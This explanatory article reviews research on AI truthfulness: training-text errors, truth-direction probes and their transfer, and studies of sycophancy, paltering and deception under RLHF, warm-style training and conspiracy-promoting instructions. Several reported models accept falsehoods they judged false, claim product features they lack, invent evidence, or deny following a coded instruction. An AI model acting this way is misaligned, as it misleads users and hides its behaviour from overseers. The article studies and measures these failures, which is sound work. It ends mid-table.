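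Training text often contains both a true and a false answer to the same question. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied when a model comes to prefer the true one. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. The errors were random in one condition and coherent in the other, where one false rule produced the wrong answer to every problem of a given type.

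The experiment was based on the idea that a model that predicts text well has, in effect, compressed it into a short description. Correct arithmetic follows compact rules, but random errors follow none, so the model would have to memorize them one at a time. A coherent false rule is as compact as the true one, so training would not favor either.

Testing this is harder than it seems. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten wrong ones. The correct answer beats any single wrong answer by ten to one, but the model treats truth and error as equally likely. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the possible errors together:

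Share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would have a share of 50%. A model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) had a share of 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against a coherent rule. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth on this measure, although part of their shortfall came from assigning probability to errors that never appeared in the training text.

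In a further experiment with larger models, a visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared, so the model could learn to predict the error. The shares for a model with 474 million parameters were:

| Errors in the training text | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 97.2% |
| Random | 54.9% |
| One coherent false rule | 49.9% |
| Chosen by a digit the model could learn to use | 43.4% |

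The truth loses its advantage when the model can learn to predict the error. In the last row, though, the correct answer was still more probable than the particular error in the training text. The low share could reflect less confidence in the arithmetic rather than a preference for falsehood.

Krestnikov's results went against the compression explanation, which predicts that models will prefer the truth more strongly when the false rule takes more information to store. He varied the number of constants in the false rule from 1 to 64, and at 86 million parameters the truth's share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. He has withdrawn his earlier claim that the preference grows with the length of the false rule, and now treats compression as the motivation for the work, not a measured result. The result with one constant is also an exception to the main finding, because the false rule was coherent and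 the model still slightly preferred the truth.

The model favored coherent errors more as they became more common. It preferred the false system in 72% of comparisons when that system made up 60% of the training text, and in 90% when it made up 80%. Random errors do less harm to the answers a model writes, because each error is rare and the correct answer can still be more probable than any one of them. Models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of new problems when trained with random errors and 35.5% when trained with coherent errors.

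These are tiny models trained on artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. If the pattern carries over, models should do well on subjects where people make scattered mistakes and badly where many people make the same one. An outdated benefit rate is a coherent error of this kind, because every page written before the change gives the same figure, and those pages may for a long time outnumber the ones that give the new figure.

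### Inherited and live correction

Krestnikov's experiments concern corrections that reach a model through its training text. Reynolds asks what else can correct a model, and proposes an account of where models can be expected to succeed or fail. His unit of analysis is the "arrangement", a language model together with the prompts, records, tools, sensors and human reviewers available for a task. He calls an arrangement's output "answerable" to a fact if a mismatch between them can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws.

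A laboratory that weighs standards, keeps calibration logs and checks its results can discover that it was wrong to report "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A language model that writes the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports has no way to discover the error. The sentence means the same thing in both cases and may be true in both, but only the laboratory would be likely to report a different figure if the sample contained 5 mg.

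Reynolds calls correction inherited through the training text "derivative answerability". Live answerability requires that a new mismatch can reach the current answer. What he calls corrective control also requires that the evidence reaches the arrangement, that the check is sufficiently independent of the thing it checks, that the mismatch can be traced to its source, and that the revision improves the answer. Reynolds divides these conditions into five features, each of which comes in degrees, so some arrangements can't be clearly ranked. For example, there may be no clear order between an arrangement that has an excellent independent check but receives new evidence late and one that receives evidence at once but checks it poorly.

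Reynolds expects each addition to a text-only model to help with particular tasks:

| Addition | Where it should help most |
|---|---|
| None (text only) | Tasks where past correction survives in the training text |
| Comparing several of the model's own answers | Tasks where the answers lack coherence |
| Retrieval of documents | Tasks that depend on access to records |
| Running code | Errors that a failed test or error message exposes |
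| Images and other non-text input | Some perceptual tasks, before calibrated measurement |
| Training on human preferences | Conversational fit, before answerability |

If any of these additions improved all tasks alike, that would count against the account. Reynolds also sets the harder test of predicting the results of new combinations of tasks and tools better than a simpler theory does. The simpler theory, that a system does better whenever it has more information relevant to the task, would also predict much of the table. The framework is one author's work, and the tests he proposes have not yet been run.

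The ChatGPT results on research hypotheses offer some indirect support for Reynolds's prediction that comparing a model's answers with one another adds little when the model lacks the facts. GPT-5 mini was right in three or fewer of its ten answers for 17.9% of the hypotheses, so the majority answer would be wrong for those. The majority could therefore be right on at most 82.1%, barely better than the 80% for a single answer. But the simpler theory predicts this too, since repeating a question adds no information.

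An error by Gemini in Full Fact's benchmark fits his distinction between receiving evidence and having corrective control. On 4 August, Gemini was asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, and it answered 12,210. TRT Haber explains that Gemini took the total of 14,526 arrivals up to 1 August and subtracted the 2,316 recorded in July, but did not subtract those who arrived on 1 August. Gemini had live evidence, with figures only days old, and its subtraction was correct, but it lacked a check that would have caught the extra day.

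Other evidence suggests that retrieval's effects are harder to predict than they appear from the table. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs knowledge of a subject to search it well, since one that doesn't recognize an acronym may look up the wrong thing. If so, retrieval would help least on the subjects where a model most needs it. Retrieval can also bring in poor sources. In the Forum AI study, 35% of answers to foreign policy questions cited state-controlled media such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT. These outlets have reasons to mislead on some questions, though an answer that cites them may still be true.

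A lack of live correction also can't explain most of the errors on the 6,000 exact questions. Fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information first published in 2025, so nearly all the answers were available well before the newest models finished training. Inherited correction must therefore be uneven too, and a theory of why models know some subjects better than others has to explain which facts models retain from training as well as the effect of their tools. Testing Reynolds's predictions would require giving the same model the same questions with and without a search tool and comparing the results by subject, which none of these studies did.

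## Do models represent truth in the same way across subjects?

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model lacks a fact or has it and fails to use it, so researchers examine the model's internal activity. If a model represented truth in the same way in every subject, one probe trained on that activity could detect which statements the model represents as true in chemistry, law and celebrity gossip. Otherwise, a probe that works in chemistry may not work in law.

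### How a probe works

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train a probe on these numbers in five steps:

1. Collect statements known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
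2. Run each statement through the model and record the numbers that one layer produces for the final period, when the model has processed the whole sentence.
3. Subtract the average of each number over all the training statements.
4. Find a set of weights, one per number, that gives true statements a high probability and false ones a low probability.
5. Test the weights on statements left out of the training.

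The probability is

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

where h is the list of numbers for a statement, w is the list of weights, and w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which researchers call a truth direction, and a statement gets a higher score the further it lies along it. To transfer a probe, they keep the weights fixed and apply them to statements about another subject.

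Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and ranking every false statement above every true one gives 0.

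A probe can score well without detecting anything like a belief. If the sentence has no final period, its last token is part of the answer, and the probe can learn which words tend to be correct. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found that removing the period raised the average AUROC before the first layer, where the model has not yet processed the sentence, from 0.500 to 0.534.

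Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor, which is what simple inputs such as the wording already predict, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could predict. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

Share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

How good a score is depends on its floor and ceiling. A score of 0.6 is a quarter of the way from a floor of 0.5 to a ceiling of 0.9, but three quarters of the way from 0 to 0.8. Garg applied this idea to four well-known studies of language models, including one on truth. The text alone largely explained some of the results, but the truth probes did better than the wording alone would explain.

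### The dispute over a single direction

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark reported that a single direction separated true statements from false ones and carried over to other topics and sentence structures. A few months before, Levinstein and Herrmann had found that probes from an earlier study failed on negated statements. For example, a probe that had learned to recognize "The city of Paris is in France" failed on "The city of Paris is not in Australia."

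Researchers disagree partly because they look at different layers. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes were nearly perfect on simple statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones, meaning they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both. The early probes seem to have picked up a mixture of truth and the presence of "not", which the model separates only in later layers.

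The type of task also matters, even within one subject. Probes could detect the truth of simple statements about cities in early layers. But for "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", they worked only in later layers, as they did for arithmetic. Transfer got worse as statements required more steps to check. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the truth direction, and could improve transfer among tasks that required only recall. A probe's failure in a new subject may therefore reflect a harder task or a different prompt.

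Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that models develop a truth direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second. They trained tiny models on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random. The models first memorized the facts and then, more slowly, developed a direction that separated correct from incorrect pairs.

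In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But those labels concern whether an event happened, and an accurate article can mention several events that didn't. In the tiny models, "true" also meant only "usual in the training text", so they could represent a widespread misconception as true.

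### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides of the dispute were partly right. They propose that a model contains some directions that separate true from false in nearly every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. They mainly tested Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights Meta has released. Training a probe requires access to the weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on most leading commercial models.

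They tested five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example of a true or accepted statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100 °C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong |

Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote about 1,200 statements of each kind except the ethical one, and half of them were false. The ethical set came from an existing collection of 4,000 short descriptions of actions. Its labels record what people generally accept as right, so a probe trained on it may detect agreement with common opinion.

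Ying and colleagues also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favored a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the expert's. They paired each lie with a case that had the same question and expert, except that the expert favored the model's original answer.

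In the second set, the user told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the text that followed was sometimes true and sometimes false. True statements were labeled as lies because they broke the user's instruction. This labeling is debatable, and it changes how we should read the results, because a probe that only detected whether a sentence was true would have an AUROC near 0 on this set, not 0.5.

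Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four. For instance, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. But on the two sets of lies, these probes scored only about 0.55, barely better than guessing. For the pretend-dishonest set, this suggests that the instruction disturbed the signal, since a probe that still tracked literal truth would have ranked the statements backwards.

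Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and in each domain it did about as well as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. For example, suppose one internal number is higher for true statements in every subject, a second only in chemistry and a third only in law. A probe trained on chemistry may rely on the second number and fail in law, even though the first would have worked in both.

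But a probe could succeed after joint training even without a shared signal. In the same example, it could add the second and third numbers and do well in both subjects without using the first. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may likewise be sums of specific ones. A stronger test would be to train the probe on every domain but one and score it on the one left out. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may escape even a probe trained on many types.

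They also found narrower directions by removing the general ones from the model's internal activity and training new probes on what remained. These probes worked well in their own domain and were close to chance elsewhere. When they removed the signal for just one kind of truth, the probes for the other kinds still worked in their own domains but transferred to only some of the others. This is the best evidence that some directions are shared by several domains but not all.

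### Predicting where a probe will work

Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer from how closely its direction matched that of a probe trained on the target domain. The obvious measure is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It explained 56% of the variation in transfer (an R² of 0.56). A modified version explained 98%:

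Similarity = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the model's internal numbers vary together across the test statements. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 of these numbers per token in each layer, but the data varied along fewer than 100 directions. The ordinary cosine treats all 8,192 dimensions equally, while the modified version gives little weight to directions in which the data hardly vary.

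The formula also gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test statements, which makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising. If a probe trained on law separates true legal statements from false ones almost perfectly, another probe with closely matching scores must separate them well too. And since the calculation requires a probe trained on law, researchers can't use it to predict whether a chemistry probe will work in a subject for which they have no labeled statements.

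### What post-training changes

Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, which have only been pre-trained. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth and tested them on sycophantic lying. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes' AUROC was 0.74 for the base version and 0.62 for the chat version. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 0.74 for the base version and 0.59 for the chat version.

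Post-training therefore seems to make models represent sycophantic answers less like other false statements. A developer who checks a probe on plain factual errors could miss cases where a chat model contradicts its own earlier answer to agree with a user. The effect is less consistent in Qwen models, where it appeared only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more strongly. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but post-training could also cause both changes independently.

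### True, false and unknown

The probes described so far must place every statement somewhere between true and false, even if the model has no information about it. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau would have no basis for representing it as false. A probe can therefore transfer poorly to a subject because the model lacks information about that subject, rather than because it represents truth differently there.

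In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes to classify statements as true, false, or neither. They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about city locations, uses of medicines, and word meanings. The "neither" statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Ordinary true-or-false probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, and they transferred poorly between the three subjects. The three-category probes did better.

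Their results also suggest that models don't represent falsehood as the exact opposite of truth. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the two span. It would be close to 1 if they lay at opposite ends of one line, but for the best probe it averaged 1.93, close to the maximum of 2. A low score for truth therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents a statement as false.

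Labelling made-up statements as true can also shift a probe's boundary between true statements and the rest. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used the same three subjects and 16 open models. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then retrained it after moving some of the statements that were neither true nor false into the "true" group. The models' internal activity stayed the same, so any change in the probe's classifications came from the new labels.

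When Dies and colleagues relabeled statements containing invented names, up to 40% of the verdicts flipped. For statements from familiar fiction, such as ones about the city of Bikini Bottom, at most 8.2% flipped. They conclude that familiarity matters more than the form of the sentence. This is plausible, but the names from fiction also had unusual letter patterns, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

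The 40% came from word meanings, but this doesn't show that models represent that subject least stably. The word-meanings set contained 3,500 statements with invented words and 2,469 true ones, so relabeling more than doubled the "true" group. For city locations, relabeling added 1,752 statements to 2,768 true ones. A fair comparison between subjects would relabel the same proportion in each.

Vicidomini, an independent researcher, asked how much of the truth signal lies along one axis. He took pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracted the model's internal numbers for one sentence from those for the other, and used the main direction of these differences as the axis. The table compares this axis with an ordinary probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model.

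| Material | Single axis | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts the model knew | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs with many obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs mixing such facts with common misconceptions | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The single axis was only slightly worse than the ordinary probe on either set of facts alone, but much worse on the mixture. There, it had to fit several kinds of material with one direction, while the ordinary probe could combine several directions. The misconceptions came from a different dataset, so some of the drop in performance may be due to sentence format.

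How a model represents truth can depend heavily on the format of the text. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on common misconceptions had an AUROC of only 0.18 to 0.47 on a dataset with long passages and questions. A new probe trained on that dataset reached 0.99, so the information was present, but in a direction almost at right angles to the original one.

Vicidomini also found a separate axis for each of 33 types of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, in 14 models with about 3 billion parameters or fewer. He compared how the models arranged these axes relative to one another, and all 91 pairs of models showed some agreement. The average correlation was 0.798 after he adjusted for measurement noise and left out the types of fact on which the models did poorly. These small models therefore represent truth somewhat differently for different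 types of fact, but the differences follow a similar pattern across models.

### Encoding truth and using it

A probe can detect information that doesn't affect what the model writes. In the early model GPT-J, a probe identified true statements far more often than the model's own answers did. A probe's high AUROC in a domain is therefore evidence that the model encodes truth there, but it doesn't show that the model's claims there are sensitive to truth.

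Researchers can test this by changing the signal and seeing whether the answers change, a method called steering. Ying and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much more likely the model was to produce the correct one. They then added a truth direction to the model's internal activity and measured again.

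Steering with directions specific to one domain raised the logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 0.05 on average, while steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the correct answer started out four times as probable as the wrong one, these changes would make it about 4.2 times and 3.7 times as probable, respectively. The effect was largest where the model was already confident and correct, and smallest where it favored the wrong answer. Steering thus slightly changed the model's confidence but did not reliably correct its mistakes.

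Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for changing its behavior. The experiment only partly supports this, because the questions were all factual. The general direction came from training that also included sycophantic lying, so it may have been a poor match for them. The direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a control to their steering experiment. After a phrase such as "The city of Riga is in", they pushed the model's activity towards or away from truth and compared the effect on the correct ending, "Latvia", with the effect on a random ending of the same length. This comparison cancels out any push that makes every word more probable. The remaining effect was 0.439 standard deviations for their best probe and 0.155 for a probe of the kind Marks and Tegmark used. This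 is good evidence that the truth direction influences what the model writes, but the figures combine all three subjects.

A causal test of truth-sensitivity would need to measure each subject separately. We could measure how much more often the model affirms true statements than false ones, then remove the truth signal and measure this gap again. Suppose the gap is 80 percentage points in both medicine and law. If removing the signal cuts it to 30 in medicine but only to 77 in law, and removing a random direction instead leaves it at 78 in both, then the model relies heavily on that signal in medicine and hardly at all in law. This could happen even if a probe detected truth equally well in both subjects.

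The change also has to be specific, or the researchers may simply have damaged the model. What should change and what should stay the same depends on the domain:

| Domain | Should change | Should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Whether the model accepts a definition | Its ability to use the word in a sentence |
| Places and medicines | Whether it affirms a known fact | Its "I don't know" about invented names |
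| Arithmetic | Whether it accepts a proposed result | Its ability to read the numbers |
| Logic | Whether it accepts a conclusion | Whether it accepts the premises |
| Fiction | Whether it affirms that Peter Pan can fly | Its statement that Peter Pan is a fictional character |
| Ethics | Whether it calls an action wrong | Its description of the action |
| Replies to a mistaken user | Whether it keeps its own correct answer | Its agreement with users who are right |

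For arithmetic, researchers would have to intervene in later layers, where the signal appears. In every domain, they would also have to remove more than one direction. Ying and colleagues found five directions, all at right angles to one another, that each separated true from false statements well across domains. If a model can use the other four when researchers remove one, its answers may not change even though it normally uses the removed direction.

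## How do audience, instructions and rewards change a model's regard for truth?

Researchers can test the link between a model's beliefs and its claims without looking inside the model, by asking the same question while changing who asks it, the model's instructions, or what its training rewarded.

### Training a shop assistant to please

In the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues varied the data for the cheapest product because the customer would be most pleased to find the feature there, which gave the assistant the strongest incentive to say yes. After the assistant was trained with RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, evaluators gave more than 80% of its replies the top rating.

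The table shows what Llama-3-8b claimed before and after the training, in percentages of each row.

| Product data | Claimed present | Uncertain | Claimed absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| No information | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

After training, the model said it was unsure in 9.7% of cases where the entry was blank, down from 62.3%. The training also lowered Cramér's V from 0.575 to 0.269 and raised the Bullshit Index by 0.285.

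Liang and colleagues conclude that the training increased deception more when the model had no information about a feature than when it knew the feature was absent, but this depends on the measure. The odds of a positive claim rose more when information was missing (about 21-fold, compared with 16-fold for absent features), but the rate of positive claims rose more when the feature was absent (almost sixfold, compared with roughly fourfold for missing information).

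The training also increased paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead. An adviser palters by praising a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its high risk. Liang and colleagues used another language model to look for paltering and three other kinds of bullshit in the replies, and estimated how much each kind reduced the value customers got from their choices. With the other kinds held constant, paltering reduced this value by 0.49 points on the study's scale before the training and 0.89 after it. Unverified claims reduced it by about the same amount before (0.58) and after (0.53). Like Carson's evasive politician, a speaker who palters would pass a test that only compares claims with beliefs.

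These categories are hard to apply. The people Liang and colleagues asked to label replies barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's α was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The grading model matched the majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time.

The size of the effect may differ in current systems, since the model was small and the training rewarded only immediate satisfaction. Within the study, paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios, but only 7.9% in a broader set of advice scenarios and 4.1% on political questions.

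Instructions can have a similar effect without any training. When Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve both the user and an institution with commercial interests, unverified claims rose by 26.1% in GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling models to reason before answering didn't reliably help. In GPT-4o-mini it increased paltering by 11.5% and empty rhetoric by 20.9%.

### Warm models and sad users

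Developers can also weaken the link between what a model says and what is true by changing its tone, even if they never reward a false answer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content or accuracy. They trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies and asked each model factual questions before and after training.

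The warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. It rose by 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe the warm models as "up to 30% less accurate". This confuses percentages with percentage points, because the 30 is the top of a range of increases in the error rate, measured in points. If a model's error rate rises by the average amount, from 10% to 17.43%, it makes 74% more errors, but its accuracy falls by only about 8%, from 90% to 82.57%.

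Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the questions with an added sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or the stakes. In some versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Added to the question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| The user is sad | 11.9 |
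| The user admires or defers to the model | 5.24 |
| Something is at stake, much or little | 7.42 |
| The user believes a wrong answer | 11 |
| The user believes a wrong answer and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

The sadness result is the most informative because a user's mood is no evidence about whether the Earth is flat, whereas their opinion is at least weak evidence. Sadness should make no difference to the answer, yet it widened the gap between warm and original models by 60%. Mentioning the stakes left the gap unchanged, but this result combines high and low stakes, so we can't tell whether high stakes alone made the warm models more careful.

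The warm models seem to have kept most of their knowledge. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. This suggests that the problem was mainly in the link between what the models believed and what they claimed, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't measure what the models believed about the questions they got wrong. A developer who ran only the standard tests would have missed the problem.

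Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. The warm style therefore seems to be responsible for the extra errors, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it, caused smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that real users may rarely share something personal when they ask a factual question.

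### Agreeing with a falsehood the model made up

Sycophancy is easier to prove when researchers know that the model could recognize the falsehood. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, had models invent the falsehoods themselves. Their test, called HAUNT and led by the Rochester Institute of Technology, covers 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels and has three steps:

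1. The model writes two true and two false statements about a film or novel.
2. It receives the statements without their labels and judges each one true or false, or says that it doesn't know.
3. A user tells the model that the two false statements describe their favorite scenes.

Gemini, for example, invented a scene in the Indian film *3 Idiots* in which the hero accepts a scholarship to study abroad. When the user called the scene a favorite, Gemini praised the choice and explained why it was satisfying.

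The table gives the results for films. The middle column shows how often each model's true-or-false judgments matched the labels on statements written by all five models.

| Model | Correct judgments | Accepted its own false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 94.8% | Very few |
| GPT-5 | 92.7% | 13.3% |
| Grok 4 | 91.7% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.9% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 90.6% | 64.6% |

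Grok 4 was only about one point better than Gemini and DeepSeek at judging the statements, but it accepted its own falsehoods less than a fifth as often. When a model gave in, it had usually already judged the statement false, which is strong evidence that the models were making claims they did not believe. The later conference version, *What About the Scene With the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), adds six open-weight models, which did markedly worse. The chatbots people use on the web may behave differently from the versions the researchers tested, according to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*.

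A weakness of HAUNT is that the user's favorite scenes are always false, so a model that denied every scene a user mentioned would get a perfect score. Another experiment by Dutta and colleagues shows why this matters. A user asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each film and then pressed the point. A search of the dialogue found a Hitler reference in 11.6% of the films. Claude Opus 4 agreed there was such a scene in 9.2% of films, and GPT-5 in 67.9%.

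Claude looks far more truthful on these figures. But from the precision and recall that Dutta and colleagues report, we can work out how often each model said yes to films with a reference and to films without one:

| Model | Yes, with a reference | Yes, without one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 29.6% | ≈6.6% | ≈23 points |
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | ≈64% | ≈24 points |

The two models' answers depended on the facts to about the same degree, and their d′ scores are also close, at about 1.0 for Claude and 0.8 for GPT-5. The models differed in how readily they said yes, with a criterion of about 1.0 for Claude and −0.8 for GPT-5. Claude missed most of the real references, and GPT-5 accepted scenes that don't exist. Accepting a false scene is probably worse for the user, since the models often invented convincing dialogue to go with it. But a low rate of agreement alone doesn't show that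 a model resists pressure because its answers depend on the facts.

GPT-5 also gave in far more often to the Hitler question than to falsehoods it had made up itself. It probably didn't have a firm belief about every line of dialogue in 1,000 films, so it had little reason to reject a user's suggestion. Similarly, when the product entry was blank, the retrained Llama-3-8b had no information to contradict and usually answered yes.

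### Permission to lie and instructions to be accurate

Whoever deploys a model can also tell it which side to argue. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. The researchers used an AI system with web access to rate the accuracy of the model's claims from 0 to 100, and counted claims rated below 40 as false. By the same method, 91% of the theories were false, so a model told to argue for a theory was nearly always defending a false one.

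The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of claims supporting the model's assigned side that were false.

| Version and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, allowed to lie | 26.5 | 11.8 |
| Standard, allowed to lie | 22.8 | 4.5 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 5.9 | 4.0 |

Standard GPT-4o had permission to lie whether it argued for or against the conspiracy, but its share of false claims was about five times as large when it argued in favor. Arguing against the conspiracy required less invented evidence because the truth supported that side. The effect of permission alone is unclear, because no participants talked to a model that had neither permission to lie nor an instruction to be accurate.

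The accuracy instruction cut false claims supporting the conspiracy theory by about three quarters. It contained no facts about chemtrails or the moon landing, so GPT-4o must already have been able to recognize many of its false claims as doubtful. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model no longer did so, and it often argued against the theory while setting out the facts. With the instruction, participants' belief in the theory rose by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.9 points when the model could lie.

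Some of the remaining effect came from paltering, in which a model picks out suspicious but true details and leaves out the context that explains them. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, participants came to believe the theory more, by 5.1 points under the accuracy instruction and by 11.5 points when standard GPT-4o could lie. Telling a model to say only true things might therefore protect users less than telling it to leave them with a true impression, although Costello and colleagues didn't test the second instruction.

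In the fourth experiment, they told four newer models to argue for a theory and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |

Although instructed to promote the conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%. Its low share of false claims therefore doesn't show that it can promote a conspiracy theory honestly, but it does show that a developer can release a capable model whose claims stay mostly true when its instructions favor falsehood. Claude Opus 4.6's share of false claims was less than half of Gemini 3 Pro's, but it persuaded people at least as well, so lying more did not make a model more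 persuasive.

Following an instruction to argue one side can be honest. When a lawyer does it, the jury knows whom the lawyer represents. The participants, however, learned only after the conversation that the model had misled them.

Participants in the first two experiments also rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them, and said they learned more from the arguments in favor. In the first experiment, the average strength rating was 4.11 out of 5 for the misleading arguments and 3.84 for the opposing ones. If a developer used such ratings for RLHF, training would reward the misleading replies, much as it rewarded the shop assistant for saying yes.

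### Prompts and training for honesty

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested ways to strengthen the link between what a model believes and what it claims. They used five settings in which Claude models often lied, and trained the models on honest replies from situations unrelated to these. In some training examples, the model admitted that its instructions told it to deceive users. In others, it admitted that it had just lied, for example by telling a driver with grinding brakes that the car was safe to drive.

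This training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that told the models to be completely honest raised it to 65%. Further training on ordinary text, code or instructions helped much less, so the gain didn't come simply from the models forgetting how to lie.

The gains varied greatly between settings:

| Setting | What the model does | Result with the best method |
|---|---|---|
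| Role | Lies to suit an assigned role, such as campaign staffer | Near or above 80% honest |
| Harmful user | Gives wrong answers to users who imply that they will misuse them | Near or above 80% honest |
| Secret instruction | Follows a coded instruction but denies that it exists | Near or above 80% honest |
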